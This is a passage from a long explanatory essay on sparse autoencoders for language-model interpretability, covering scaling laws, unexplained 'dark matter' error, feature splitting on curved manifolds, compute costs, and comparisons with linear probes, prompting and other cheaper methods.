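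Counting latents is no more reliable than measuring error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied a 64-neuron network trained on three small logic tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. The researchers trained autoencoders with dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of the network. With an adequate sparsity penalty, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept rising because the autoencoders were splitting single features into spurious pieces. Nobody knows the true number of features in a commercial language model, so when researchers keep finding more with larger dictionaries, the additional features could be real or spurious.

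### Which concepts the larger dictionaries found

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage more directly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that were most active on the phrase's last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description identified that specific concept.

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. Some of their latents, including a group about earthquakes, represented concepts the smallest dictionary had missed. Others split a concept it already had. For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But even the largest dictionary was far from complete. It had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all.

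Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in text. The team tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each group. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was at least about one divided by the number of working latents. This threshold was similar for all three dictionaries and all four groups. It implies that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

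The rule also lets us estimate how much compute a larger dictionary would need. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, training text must grow in proportion to the number of working latents, and compute must grow with the square of that number. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents. A billion would be about 85 times as many and would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute.

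A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. The share of concepts with their own latent therefore understates what an autoencoder captures. This measure is still closer to what a researcher wants than reconstruction error is, because it tests whether someone could find a concept by looking through the dictionary.

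### Does the curve bend?

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect their formula to need a constant like the 0.20 above, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggested that the activations might contain other structure that is hard for autoencoders to model or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the autoencoders leave out. This is the analysis that McGrath relied on when he doubted that more compute could ever complete the reconstruction. They called the unexplained part dark matter and studied it mainly in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, using about 247,000 activations. Their method had three steps:

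1. Subtract the rebuilt activation from the original to get the error.
2. Find the linear formula that best predicts this error from the original activation.
3. Call the part that the formula predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a wide range of sizes. Engels and colleagues assumed that nonlinear error would remain constant, then fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error. The fitted curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that even an enormous dictionary would leave all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error. They interpret the part that shrinks as containing the features that the autoencoder has yet to learn, and nonlinear error as something else.

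They tested this by training new autoencoders on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error missed 59 per cent of the variation in its data, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but too small to show that nonlinear error contains no ordinary features. A more telling test improved the encoder without retraining the decoder. Its slower, more careful search for the best code reduced total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

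The extrapolation rests on narrower evidence than its reputation suggests. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error stayed flat as the dictionary grew at one middle layer in each of the two Gemma models. At the four other layers they examined this way, it fell somewhat, although Gemma Scope has too few autoencoders there to be sure.

An experiment in the dark matter paper is evidence against McGrath's suggestion, on The Cognitive Revolution, that the missing part might be irrelevant noise. Engels and colleagues put the rebuilt activation into Gemma 2 9B, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the model's lost accuracy returned. Each kind of error restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. Adding back the nonlinear part would have made no difference if later layers ignored it, so the missing part isn't irrelevant noise, at least at layer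 20. But the experiment doesn't show that the missing part holds anything a person could learn from, and it didn't include an extrapolation of the model's accuracy to larger dictionaries, the analysis McGrath wanted to see.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, though they didn't repeat the dark matter analysis. Error fell as dictionary size grew, but the rate varied widely between layers and was slowest in the middle and final layers. OpenAI had fitted its law at a single layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the model. The rate at the same relative depth in Gemma was close to OpenAI's, but a laboratory that used OpenAI's rate to plan a run on a middle layer would overestimate the improvement.

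It is harder to tell whether all these curves level off. Most layers have autoencoders of only two sizes, and two points can't show whether a curve levels off. The fits for the six layers with at least three usable sizes include a remaining error, which was larger where the activations lay on more strongly curved surfaces. Zaher and colleagues then made 150 artificial datasets with curvature they controlled. Autoencoders rebuilt the perfectly flat ones almost exactly, while greater curvature tended to leave more error at the largest dictionary size. This is consistent with the theory in Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, which concerns features that lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction.

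The Gemma result can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, because Google trained dictionaries of different sizes on different amounts of text. Zaher and colleagues concluded that larger dictionaries reduce the remaining error only slowly over the sizes anyone can train, and left open what would happen at larger sizes. Improvement that slow may be of no practical use to a laboratory with a limited budget.

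### A scaling law for training data

None of these formulas separates the amount of training from the variety of the data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated them in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* by training autoencoders repeatedly on the same stored activations. They trained 96 on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight amounts of unique data. Each averaged 32 active latents.

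Their formula for explained variance is:

EV = E∞ − A · D^(−α) − B · N_eff^(−β)

E∞ is the ceiling that explained variance approaches as both the dictionary and the data grow without limit. The next term is the loss from a finite dictionary of size D, and the last is the loss from limited data. The fitted values are E∞ = 0.760, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440 and β = 0.477. They match the measured results if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations.

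N_eff is the number of fresh activations that would be worth as much as the data actually used. If a run makes N training presentations from a store of U unique activations, it repeats each one R = N/U − 1 times after its first use, and:

N_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The lower R* is, the faster repeated activations lose their value. R* falls as the dictionary grows, and is about 8 for the largest dictionary, which has 128,000 latents. Suppose a run trains that dictionary on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. If it uses 160 million different activations eight times each, they are worth about 910 million fresh ones, and explained variance is only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than with entirely fresh data. If it uses 10 million activations 128 times each, they are worth about 90 million fresh ones, and explained variance is nearly four percentage points lower.

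With the largest training budget, the best results for each dictionary size were:

| Dictionary size | Explained variance | Gain from doubling | Unique activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 2.8 points | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 2.2 points | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 1.7 points | 160–320 million |

Koriagin and colleagues summarized the gain as two to three points per doubling, but the gain shrinks with each doubling. The best result, 0.7197, is four points below the fitted ceiling of 0.760. Extending the table by hand gives a similar ceiling of 0.77, assuming each doubling brings about three-quarters of the previous gain.

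By the formula used earlier for training costs, the largest of these runs took about 15 GPU-hours, or $30 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the collection of activations. Training a dictionary 128 times as large, with 17 million latents, on 128 times as many tokens would cost about $500,000. According to the fitted law, its explained variance would be about 75.6 per cent, 3.6 percentage points more than the $30 run achieved.

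The estimate extrapolates a long way from a narrow range, since the largest dictionary in the study was only eight times the size of the smallest. OpenAI's law has a similar limit on explained variance, 80 per cent with 32 active latents, but approaches it much more slowly. A 17-million-latent dictionary would be ten points short of the limit under OpenAI's law and less than half a point short under Koriagin's. The laws may disagree partly because they come from different models and layers. Another likely reason is that over a short range, a curve that falls quickly to a high constant looks much like one that falls slowly to a low constant. The ceiling of 0.760 is therefore a rough estimate, especially since Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once and gave no error bars.

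It also depends on how many latents may be active, so it is not a ceiling for autoencoders in general. An autoencoder of a different design, with only 32,000 latents but about 100 active per token, reached 0.763 on the same layer with half the largest training budget. Allowing more active latents improved reconstruction more than quadrupling the dictionary did, but it made the description of each activation more complicated.

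Koriagin and colleagues recommended storing the smallest set of activations that came within half a percentage point of the best result and reusing it during training. This reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64. For the smallest dictionary on the largest budget, storage fell from 9.5 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. The target model also has far less text to process. Training the autoencoder takes as much compute as before, because it still processes the same number of activations, counting repeats.

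Large dictionaries benefit less from repeating activations, because the number of unique activations needed roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size. If that trend continues, a dictionary of a million latents would need between 1.3 and 2.6 billion unique activations. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, so repetition would have saved it little if its dictionary was about that size.

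Repeating data may also make rare concepts harder to find, because repetition can't supply a concept that the data doesn't contain. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have about an 82 per cent chance of being absent from a store of 20 million activations, and a 20 per cent chance of being absent from 160 million. Such a concept affects so few activations that missing it barely changes explained variance, but it might matter to a laboratory looking for signs of dangerous behaviour.

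Koriagin and colleagues also ran standard quality tests on 24 of the autoencoders. Automated descriptions of latents scored well throughout, and the accuracy of simple classifiers built on the latents barely changed with more unique data. Feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, did not fall steadily, and in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents it increased as the data became more varied, even though explained variance improved. Each setting was run only once, so some of that increase could be chance. The tests also didn't include practical tasks such as detecting a hidden goal, so they don't show whether the extra explained variance makes an autoencoder more useful.

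## Why can extra compute be absorbed without adding knowledge?

A sparse autoencoder can use additional latents to divide up a feature it already represents. Each division lowers the training loss a little, so the run seems to be making progress even if it finds no new features. McGrath's view that better methods have to come before bigger runs depends partly on this mechanism. Such splitting is possible in theory and has been observed in real autoencoders in several experiments, but nobody has shown that it uses up most of the latents in a large run.

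### Latents around a ring

On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath described activations that lie on a ring around the origin. Each activation's position on the ring can be described by one number, its angle. But each latent is a fixed direction, so an autoencoder can only cover the ring by placing latents at different points around it. More latents can always be added, and McGrath said he could "soak up an infinitely large amount of compute" this way when all he needed was one parameter.

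Adding latents can keep lowering the autoencoder's loss because the sparsity penalty is smaller when one closely aligned latent rebuilds a point than when two do. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and four latents point north, east, south and west. Together they can rebuild any point, but a point in the north-east needs a total strength of 1.41 from two of them, while a fifth latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. The table gives the average loss for evenly spaced latents, assuming a penalty weight of 0.1 and the best possible code for each point.

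| Latents on the ring | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1224 |
| 8 | 0.1026 |
| 24 | 0.0980 |
| Unlimited | 0.0975 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that it could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

The same thing happens in more dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved it for a feature whose values cover a sphere of fixed radius. Unless the penalty is very large, adding a direction within the feature's own space lowers the average loss, even though the existing directions can already rebuild every point.

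That proof covers only autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. Designs that keep the K largest entries can split features for a different reason. A feature may have more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to represent it at once. For a feature with eight dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi's bound implies that halving a small error takes at least about 128 times as many directions if only one latent may be active. With two active latents, it takes about 8 times as many. With eight active latents, eight directions can reconstruct the feature exactly (or 16, if strengths can't be negative).

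Splitting isn't always a problem for the person reading the latents. Balsam gave the example of the days of the week, which language models can represent on a ring. An autoencoder will produce a latent for each day, which is a sensible way to think about days. He was more worried about addition. In Anthropic's study of how Claude adds numbers, Claude appeared to use a set of overlapping rules of thumb. Claude may add that way, or it may use a continuous geometric method that the interpreter model can only show in pieces.

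### Sharing a fixed number of latents

Splitting one ring does harm mainly because each latent used on the ring is unavailable for a rarer feature elsewhere. Michaud and his co-authors built this tradeoff into a model of how an autoencoder should divide its latents, which they adapted from Ari Brill's earlier model of how neural networks improve with size.

Let N be the dictionary size, nᵢ the number of latents given to feature i, pᵢ the share of activations in which that feature is present, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the average loss on the feature when it is present. Then:

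total loss = p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + p₃·L₃(n₃) + …

where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N. The losses add up like this only if each latent serves a single feature and different features lie at right angles to one another. Real autoencoders break both conditions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

In the simplest case, features are discrete, meaning each is either absent or present at full strength. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears. With one latent, it adds only the sparsity penalty, λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature i therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ·(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature appears. The best way to use N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features, so each added latent represents a new feature.

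Now number the features from most to least common and suppose that their frequencies fall as a power law:

pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

The features left out are those after number N, and their frequencies add up to something proportional to N^(−α). The loss therefore falls towards its minimum as a power law, as in the measured scaling curves. (This α and the β below have nothing to do with the constants in earlier formulas.)

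Feature manifolds change the plan. Suppose instead that every feature can use more than one latent, with returns that diminish gradually:

Lᵢ(nᵢ) = nᵢ^(−β)

One more latent on feature i then reduces the total loss by about β·pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β−1). In the best plan this amount is the same for every feature that has latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives:

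nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The outcome depends on whether β is larger or smaller than α.

- **β larger than α.** Here γ is below 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) keeps growing as more features are included. The common features take a shrinking share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. The loss falls as N^(−α).
- **β smaller than α.** Here γ is above 1, and the sum approaches a fixed value. The most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The last feature found is the one that receives about one latent, which makes the number of features found proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The loss falls as N^(−β).

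In both cases the loss follows a smooth power law, so a laboratory couldn't tell from its scaling curve which one it was in.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 1.05 ÷ 1.5 = 0.7, and the most common feature alone takes up about a third of all latents. A dictionary with a million latents finds about 7,500 features, and one with 100 million finds about 190,000, which is 25 times as many features for 100 times as many latents. The same increase in latents lowers the loss by about a fifth.

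A single manifold can absorb most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete. When β was well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. Since a discrete feature needs just one latent, about 97 million latents must have gone to the manifold.

### Whether real autoencoders are in this regime

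Michaud and colleagues say plainly that they don't know, because nobody has measured α or β for the features of a real language model.

They tried to estimate α from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope autoencoders. When they ranked the latents from most to least frequent, the firing rates fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they took to mean an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because if frequency falls as i^(−(1+α)), a slope of −0.57 means that α is −0.43. A negative α would put these autoencoders in the harmless regime. The slopes are weak evidence anyway, since they cover only latents 100 to 10,000 and splitting itself changes how often latents fire. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

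Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and their loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. With that β and an α of 0.34, the number of features found would grow as N^0.78. With an α of 0.07, the exponent would be 0.98, which is so close to proportional growth that it is hardly a problem.

The best evidence against the mechanism comes from the same experiments. Features in real models vary in strength, so the team also trained autoencoders on points whose distance from the centre ranged from 0.5 to 2. The loss then stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, because a compact set of learned directions was enough. The team calls this "arguably our most important observation", and the result was similar for two types of autoencoder.

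The encoder probably explains this. A latent fires when the activation's component along its direction passes a threshold. On a ring of radius 1, a high threshold can restrict it to activations within 14 degrees of its direction. With the same threshold, it fires within 61 degrees at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5, so it can't cover a narrow slice of the ring at every radius. If this is the reason, a better encoder could let splitting lower the loss again, but the dictionary would also become more fragmented.

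Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of splitting. Latents crowded onto one manifold would point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but few did in Gemma Scope autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97 (1 means identical directions), but in the one the team examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. An autoencoder trained on an image model had a larger share of near-duplicates, but these may simply be copies rather than signs of splitting.

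This check detects only extreme crowding. A ring must hold at least 26 evenly spaced latents before the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 0.97, and a sphere in eight dimensions can hold more than 100,000 latents with no two that similar. Gemma Scope could therefore contain a lot of splitting that the check would miss.

### Curved features in language models

Later work has made it fairly clear that language models do contain curved features and that autoencoders break them up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentences that differed in only one respect, such as a temperature, an age or a day, and recorded the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values were close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday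 to that for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

The team distinguished three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape:

- In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents is active at every point and acts as a coordinate system.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and few patches overlap.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small set accounts for the whole shape.

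All three outcomes occurred on artificial data with 48 known shapes, depending on how many latents could be active at once. On Llama, the result was dilution. The researchers trained five autoencoder designs at several sizes and sparsity levels, then counted how many latents it took to rebuild each shape. Accuracy kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit and others that tracked the decade.

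Dalili and Mahdavi found something similar for the names of months. In an existing autoencoder for Mistral-7B, another open language model, 77 latents responded to them. That is far more than a ring needs, but far fewer than the 97 million in the simulation.

The original shape can often be reassembled from the split latents. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents that tended to fire together or to exclude one another, without specifying in advance which concepts to find. The groups recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one that tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 summary of this work, gives the example of one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, which sit at opposite ends of a single temperature curve. So some of the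 knowledge that a large run seems to have wasted may be recoverable afterwards by analysis that takes little compute. But the researchers consider the grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing, and they describe it as a workaround until better interpreter models exist.

Zaher and colleagues found that error fell faster in some of Gemma's layers than in others as dictionaries grew, and curvature also helps predict these differences. In Gemma 2 9B, a single measure of curvature accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. Since curvature and scaling both change with depth, the team also left out blocks of neighbouring layers and tried to predict how quickly error fell in them. Measures of shape predicted this better than any formula based on depth alone.

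On the artificial datasets used by Zaher and colleagues, how fast error fell depended mostly on the number of dimensions along which the data varied. Curvature mainly added to the error left over, which may be why it goes with slower improvement in Gemma. The link between dimensions and speed matches the model of Michaud and colleagues, in which β depends on the shape of a feature. But Zaher's team measured error and didn't count features, so we can't tell from the study whether common manifolds were taking latents away from rare features. In their conference abstract, Zaher and colleagues claim that autoencoders meet "not a finite-resource ceiling but a geometry-dependent wall". In the full paper they write "not merely", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

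McGrath co-authored both the allocation model and the Llama study, and his company, Goodfire, is developing replacements for sparse autoencoders. The Gemma and Mistral studies come from university groups, so the evidence that curved features exist and affect autoencoders depends less on Goodfire.

### Why a falling loss doesn't count features

Autoencoders can miss features even when none of the features are curved. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a single direction, and gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents. Under the allocation model, each feature should get its own latent. With realistic frequencies, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, four designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the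 features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the K largest entries for each activation, recovered 43 per cent.

The gap was even wider when all features were equally common. The fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A similar design, which applies its limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each one, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about two-thirds of the variation. Both used the same dictionary size, so the difference came from the algorithm.

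Explained variance can also be high for a trivial reason. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the total variation along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a dictionary that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variation but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside that direction.

More latents are sometimes worth having, and a better measure would show when. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes counting the bits needed to describe which latents are active. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10 per cent of activations, independently. An autoencoder could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". A sparsity penalty favours the three latents because an average of 0.19 are active, compared with 0.20 for the two. But if each latent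 is described separately, the three take 0.95 bits per activation and the two take 0.94. If A and B occurred together nine times out of ten, the three latents would take only 0.60 bits while the two would still take 0.94, so the split would be an improvement. McGrath called description length "in some sense the ideal optimization target", but said that nobody could yet train an autoencoder on it directly.

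Splitting may also stop on its own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that larger autoencoders split into latents for digits, letters and other cases. The paper's theory shows that for some data there is a final dictionary whose latents don't split further when the autoencoder is made larger. In that case, a laboratory could in principle get past the problem by spending more on compute, although the result doesn't establish how large the dictionary would have to be for a real language model.

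### What a better assumption could save

In the simulation with 100 million latents, an interpreter model that could represent the manifold with a handful of latents would have found the same 3 million features with about 3 million latents, 33 times fewer. If compute grows with the number of latents n as n^1.65, the rule from OpenAI's autoencoders, the run would need roughly 300 times less compute, so a $300,000 run would cost about $1,000. The reduction would be much smaller if real manifolds take up dozens of latents each, as the months did in Mistral-7B.

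Dalili and Mahdavi have built a model of this kind. Its latents come in groups, each spanning a small space instead of a single direction. Sparsity applies to the number of active groups, so training doesn't reward splitting a feature within a group. They tested it on GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six, against ordinary autoencoders with the same total number of directions and the same training data. They then took the latents that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and measured how accurately these could be used to identify which member was present. Accuracy was 86 per cent using one group, compared with 69 per cent using up to six latents from the best ordinary autoencoder. In Mistral-7B, a single group represented the months in calendar order around a ring, and removing its component from the activation cut the probability of the model naming a month from 86 to 41 per cent.

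A method that needs less data could also save compute, because collecting activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training on them. So far, the evidence for such a method is a theoretical comparison involving a single feature.

The grouped model did worse than ordinary autoencoders on the usual measures. It preserved 98.7 per cent of GPT-2's predictive accuracy, while they preserved at least 99.6 per cent, and automated descriptions of its groups were less accurate. A laboratory that chose its methods by reconstruction error would have rejected the grouped model.

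## How should the value of a large run be judged?

A large run is worth paying for if its results let people do something that a cheaper method wouldn't. Sparse autoencoders have mostly failed this test when the user already knew what to look for, because simple classifiers and prompts did better at a tiny fraction of the cost. The case for them is stronger as tools for discovery, though their value there is harder to measure. A laboratory can still make a sensible decision if it funds small pilots first and decides in advance which result would make it stop.

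### Putting a price on information

McGrath's standard, that a million-dollar run should return a million dollars' worth of information, requires a way to price information. One way is to ask what the laboratory could do after the run that it couldn't do before. Suppose it wants to detect users who ask its model for help with something harmful. If the run leads to a detector worth $3 million, but a classifier costing $1,000 would have been worth $2.9 million, the run has added only $100,000. So:

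value of the run = benefit with the run − benefit with the best cheaper method

Nobody can observe these benefits in advance, and some are hard to price even afterwards. Researchers therefore use four yardsticks in their place.

| Yardstick | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations | Can improve when latents only divide up a feature already found |
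| Ratings of latents | How well a description predicts when a latent fires | Says little about whether the latent is useful |
| Downstream tasks | Performance on a practical job, compared with simpler methods | The job may not be one that autoencoders are suited to |
| Use by other researchers | What people do with a published autoencoder | Comes after the money is spent, and free tools attract use anyway |

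### Reconstruction and ratings

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still lose information that matters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained one classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and another from an autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations. On requests similar to the training examples, the second classifier scored only 0.002 lower than the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar kinds of request, it scored 0.048 lower, because the autoencoder had dropped information that the classifier needed for them.

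Ratings come closer to what people want from a latent, but they don't predict usefulness well. Wang and colleagues compared the automated ratings of their 90 autoencoders with how well the latents worked for steering, which means amplifying a latent to make the model write about a particular concept. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that for two autoencoders picked at random, the one with the higher rating is better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The team then selected the latents that most affected the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with ratings fell to about zero.

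An average rating can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable latents do all the reconstruction. The average rating would be excellent because the word pairs are easy to describe. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's rating by how often it fires.

Human raters can make mistakes too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites earlier research in which a neuron seemed to mean different things depending on which texts people used to study it.

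A useful check is to apply the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues did in 2025 using networks with random settings. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, autoencoders with automated labels seemed to do just as well on those networks as on trained ones. agarriga thinks this mostly shows that automated labelling is still poor, and notes that Heap and colleagues found better results for trained networks in small cases where the concepts in the input were known. Even if agarriga is right, a high rating is evidence that a run has learned something about the target model only if the laboratory has also rated a random network and found a lower score.

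### Tests against cheaper methods

Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests as a test because people outside interpretability care about it. The classifiers' 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, and harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

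The low-compute method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation using weights learned from labelled examples. It scored 0.999 on the final test, where the score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier based on one latent couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 latents could, but it generalized worse than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

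The team had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. After this result and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. It said that the probing result alone wouldn't have been enough to justify the change.

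The linear probe also benefited somewhat from the autoencoder. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two classes, the team noticed one for question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team removed such differences before training the final probes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their method measures what an autoencoder adds to the tools a practitioner already has:

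1. Train five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations.
2. For each task, choose the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
3. Repeat the choice with classifiers built on autoencoder latents added to the options.
4. Compare the two test scores.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, classifiers using the latents scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The team then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and, in separate tests, made one class as rare as 5 per cent. Adding the latent-based classifiers brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. Validation data is unreliable for choosing a classifier when training data is mislabelled or test text is altered, for example by a change of language, so for these cases the team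 directly compared one latent-based classifier with a standard one, which did better on average.

In their preliminary results, dictionary size made relatively little difference to how well the classifiers worked, even with dictionaries of up to a million latents. Allowing more latents to be active at once helped more. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction loss, which newer designs have improved, may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

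*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Its concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder latents, with 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma models. A language model wrote training examples for each concept. For steering, another language model marked the output on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three marks is low.

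| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. LoRA retrains a model with little compute by learning a small set of changes to its weights.

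The cheap methods used 144 training examples per concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to write, so the text for one concept cost less than a cent. At that price, examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140, plus a little computing time to collect activations. But these methods need the concepts to be named first, and in this case the names came from an autoencoder.

The two autoencoder rows show that bad labels caused most of the failure at detection. Choosing the latent with labelled examples, rather than relying on its existing label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

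Jørgensen and Hansen improved the steering result by choosing the latents differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents that fired mostly on posts with a given tag. After discarding rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though it remained below prompting. Latents picked at random, with their original labels, did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

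This is only a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags, which may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Wu and colleagues also fixed their concepts before testing the methods, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that their latents matched best. The concept a user needs may not be among the 50.

The improvement didn't require a larger dictionary. For most forums, the experiment took less than 24 hours on a single machine with H100 chips. If the machine had eight chips, that would cost less than $384 at $2 per GPU-hour. Better labels, better selection and more suitable training data have all improved results on these tasks at low cost, while larger dictionaries have helped little. But nobody has run such tests on a million-dollar autoencoder, so these results don't rule out gains at that scale.

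### The uses that these tests leave out

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't test whether autoencoders decompose activations well. Even with a perfect decomposition, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalize better than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should do better. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoder may represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones. Smith and colleagues still counted the performance gap against autoencoders, because a laboratory wants to detect harmful intent regardless of why autoencoders fall short.

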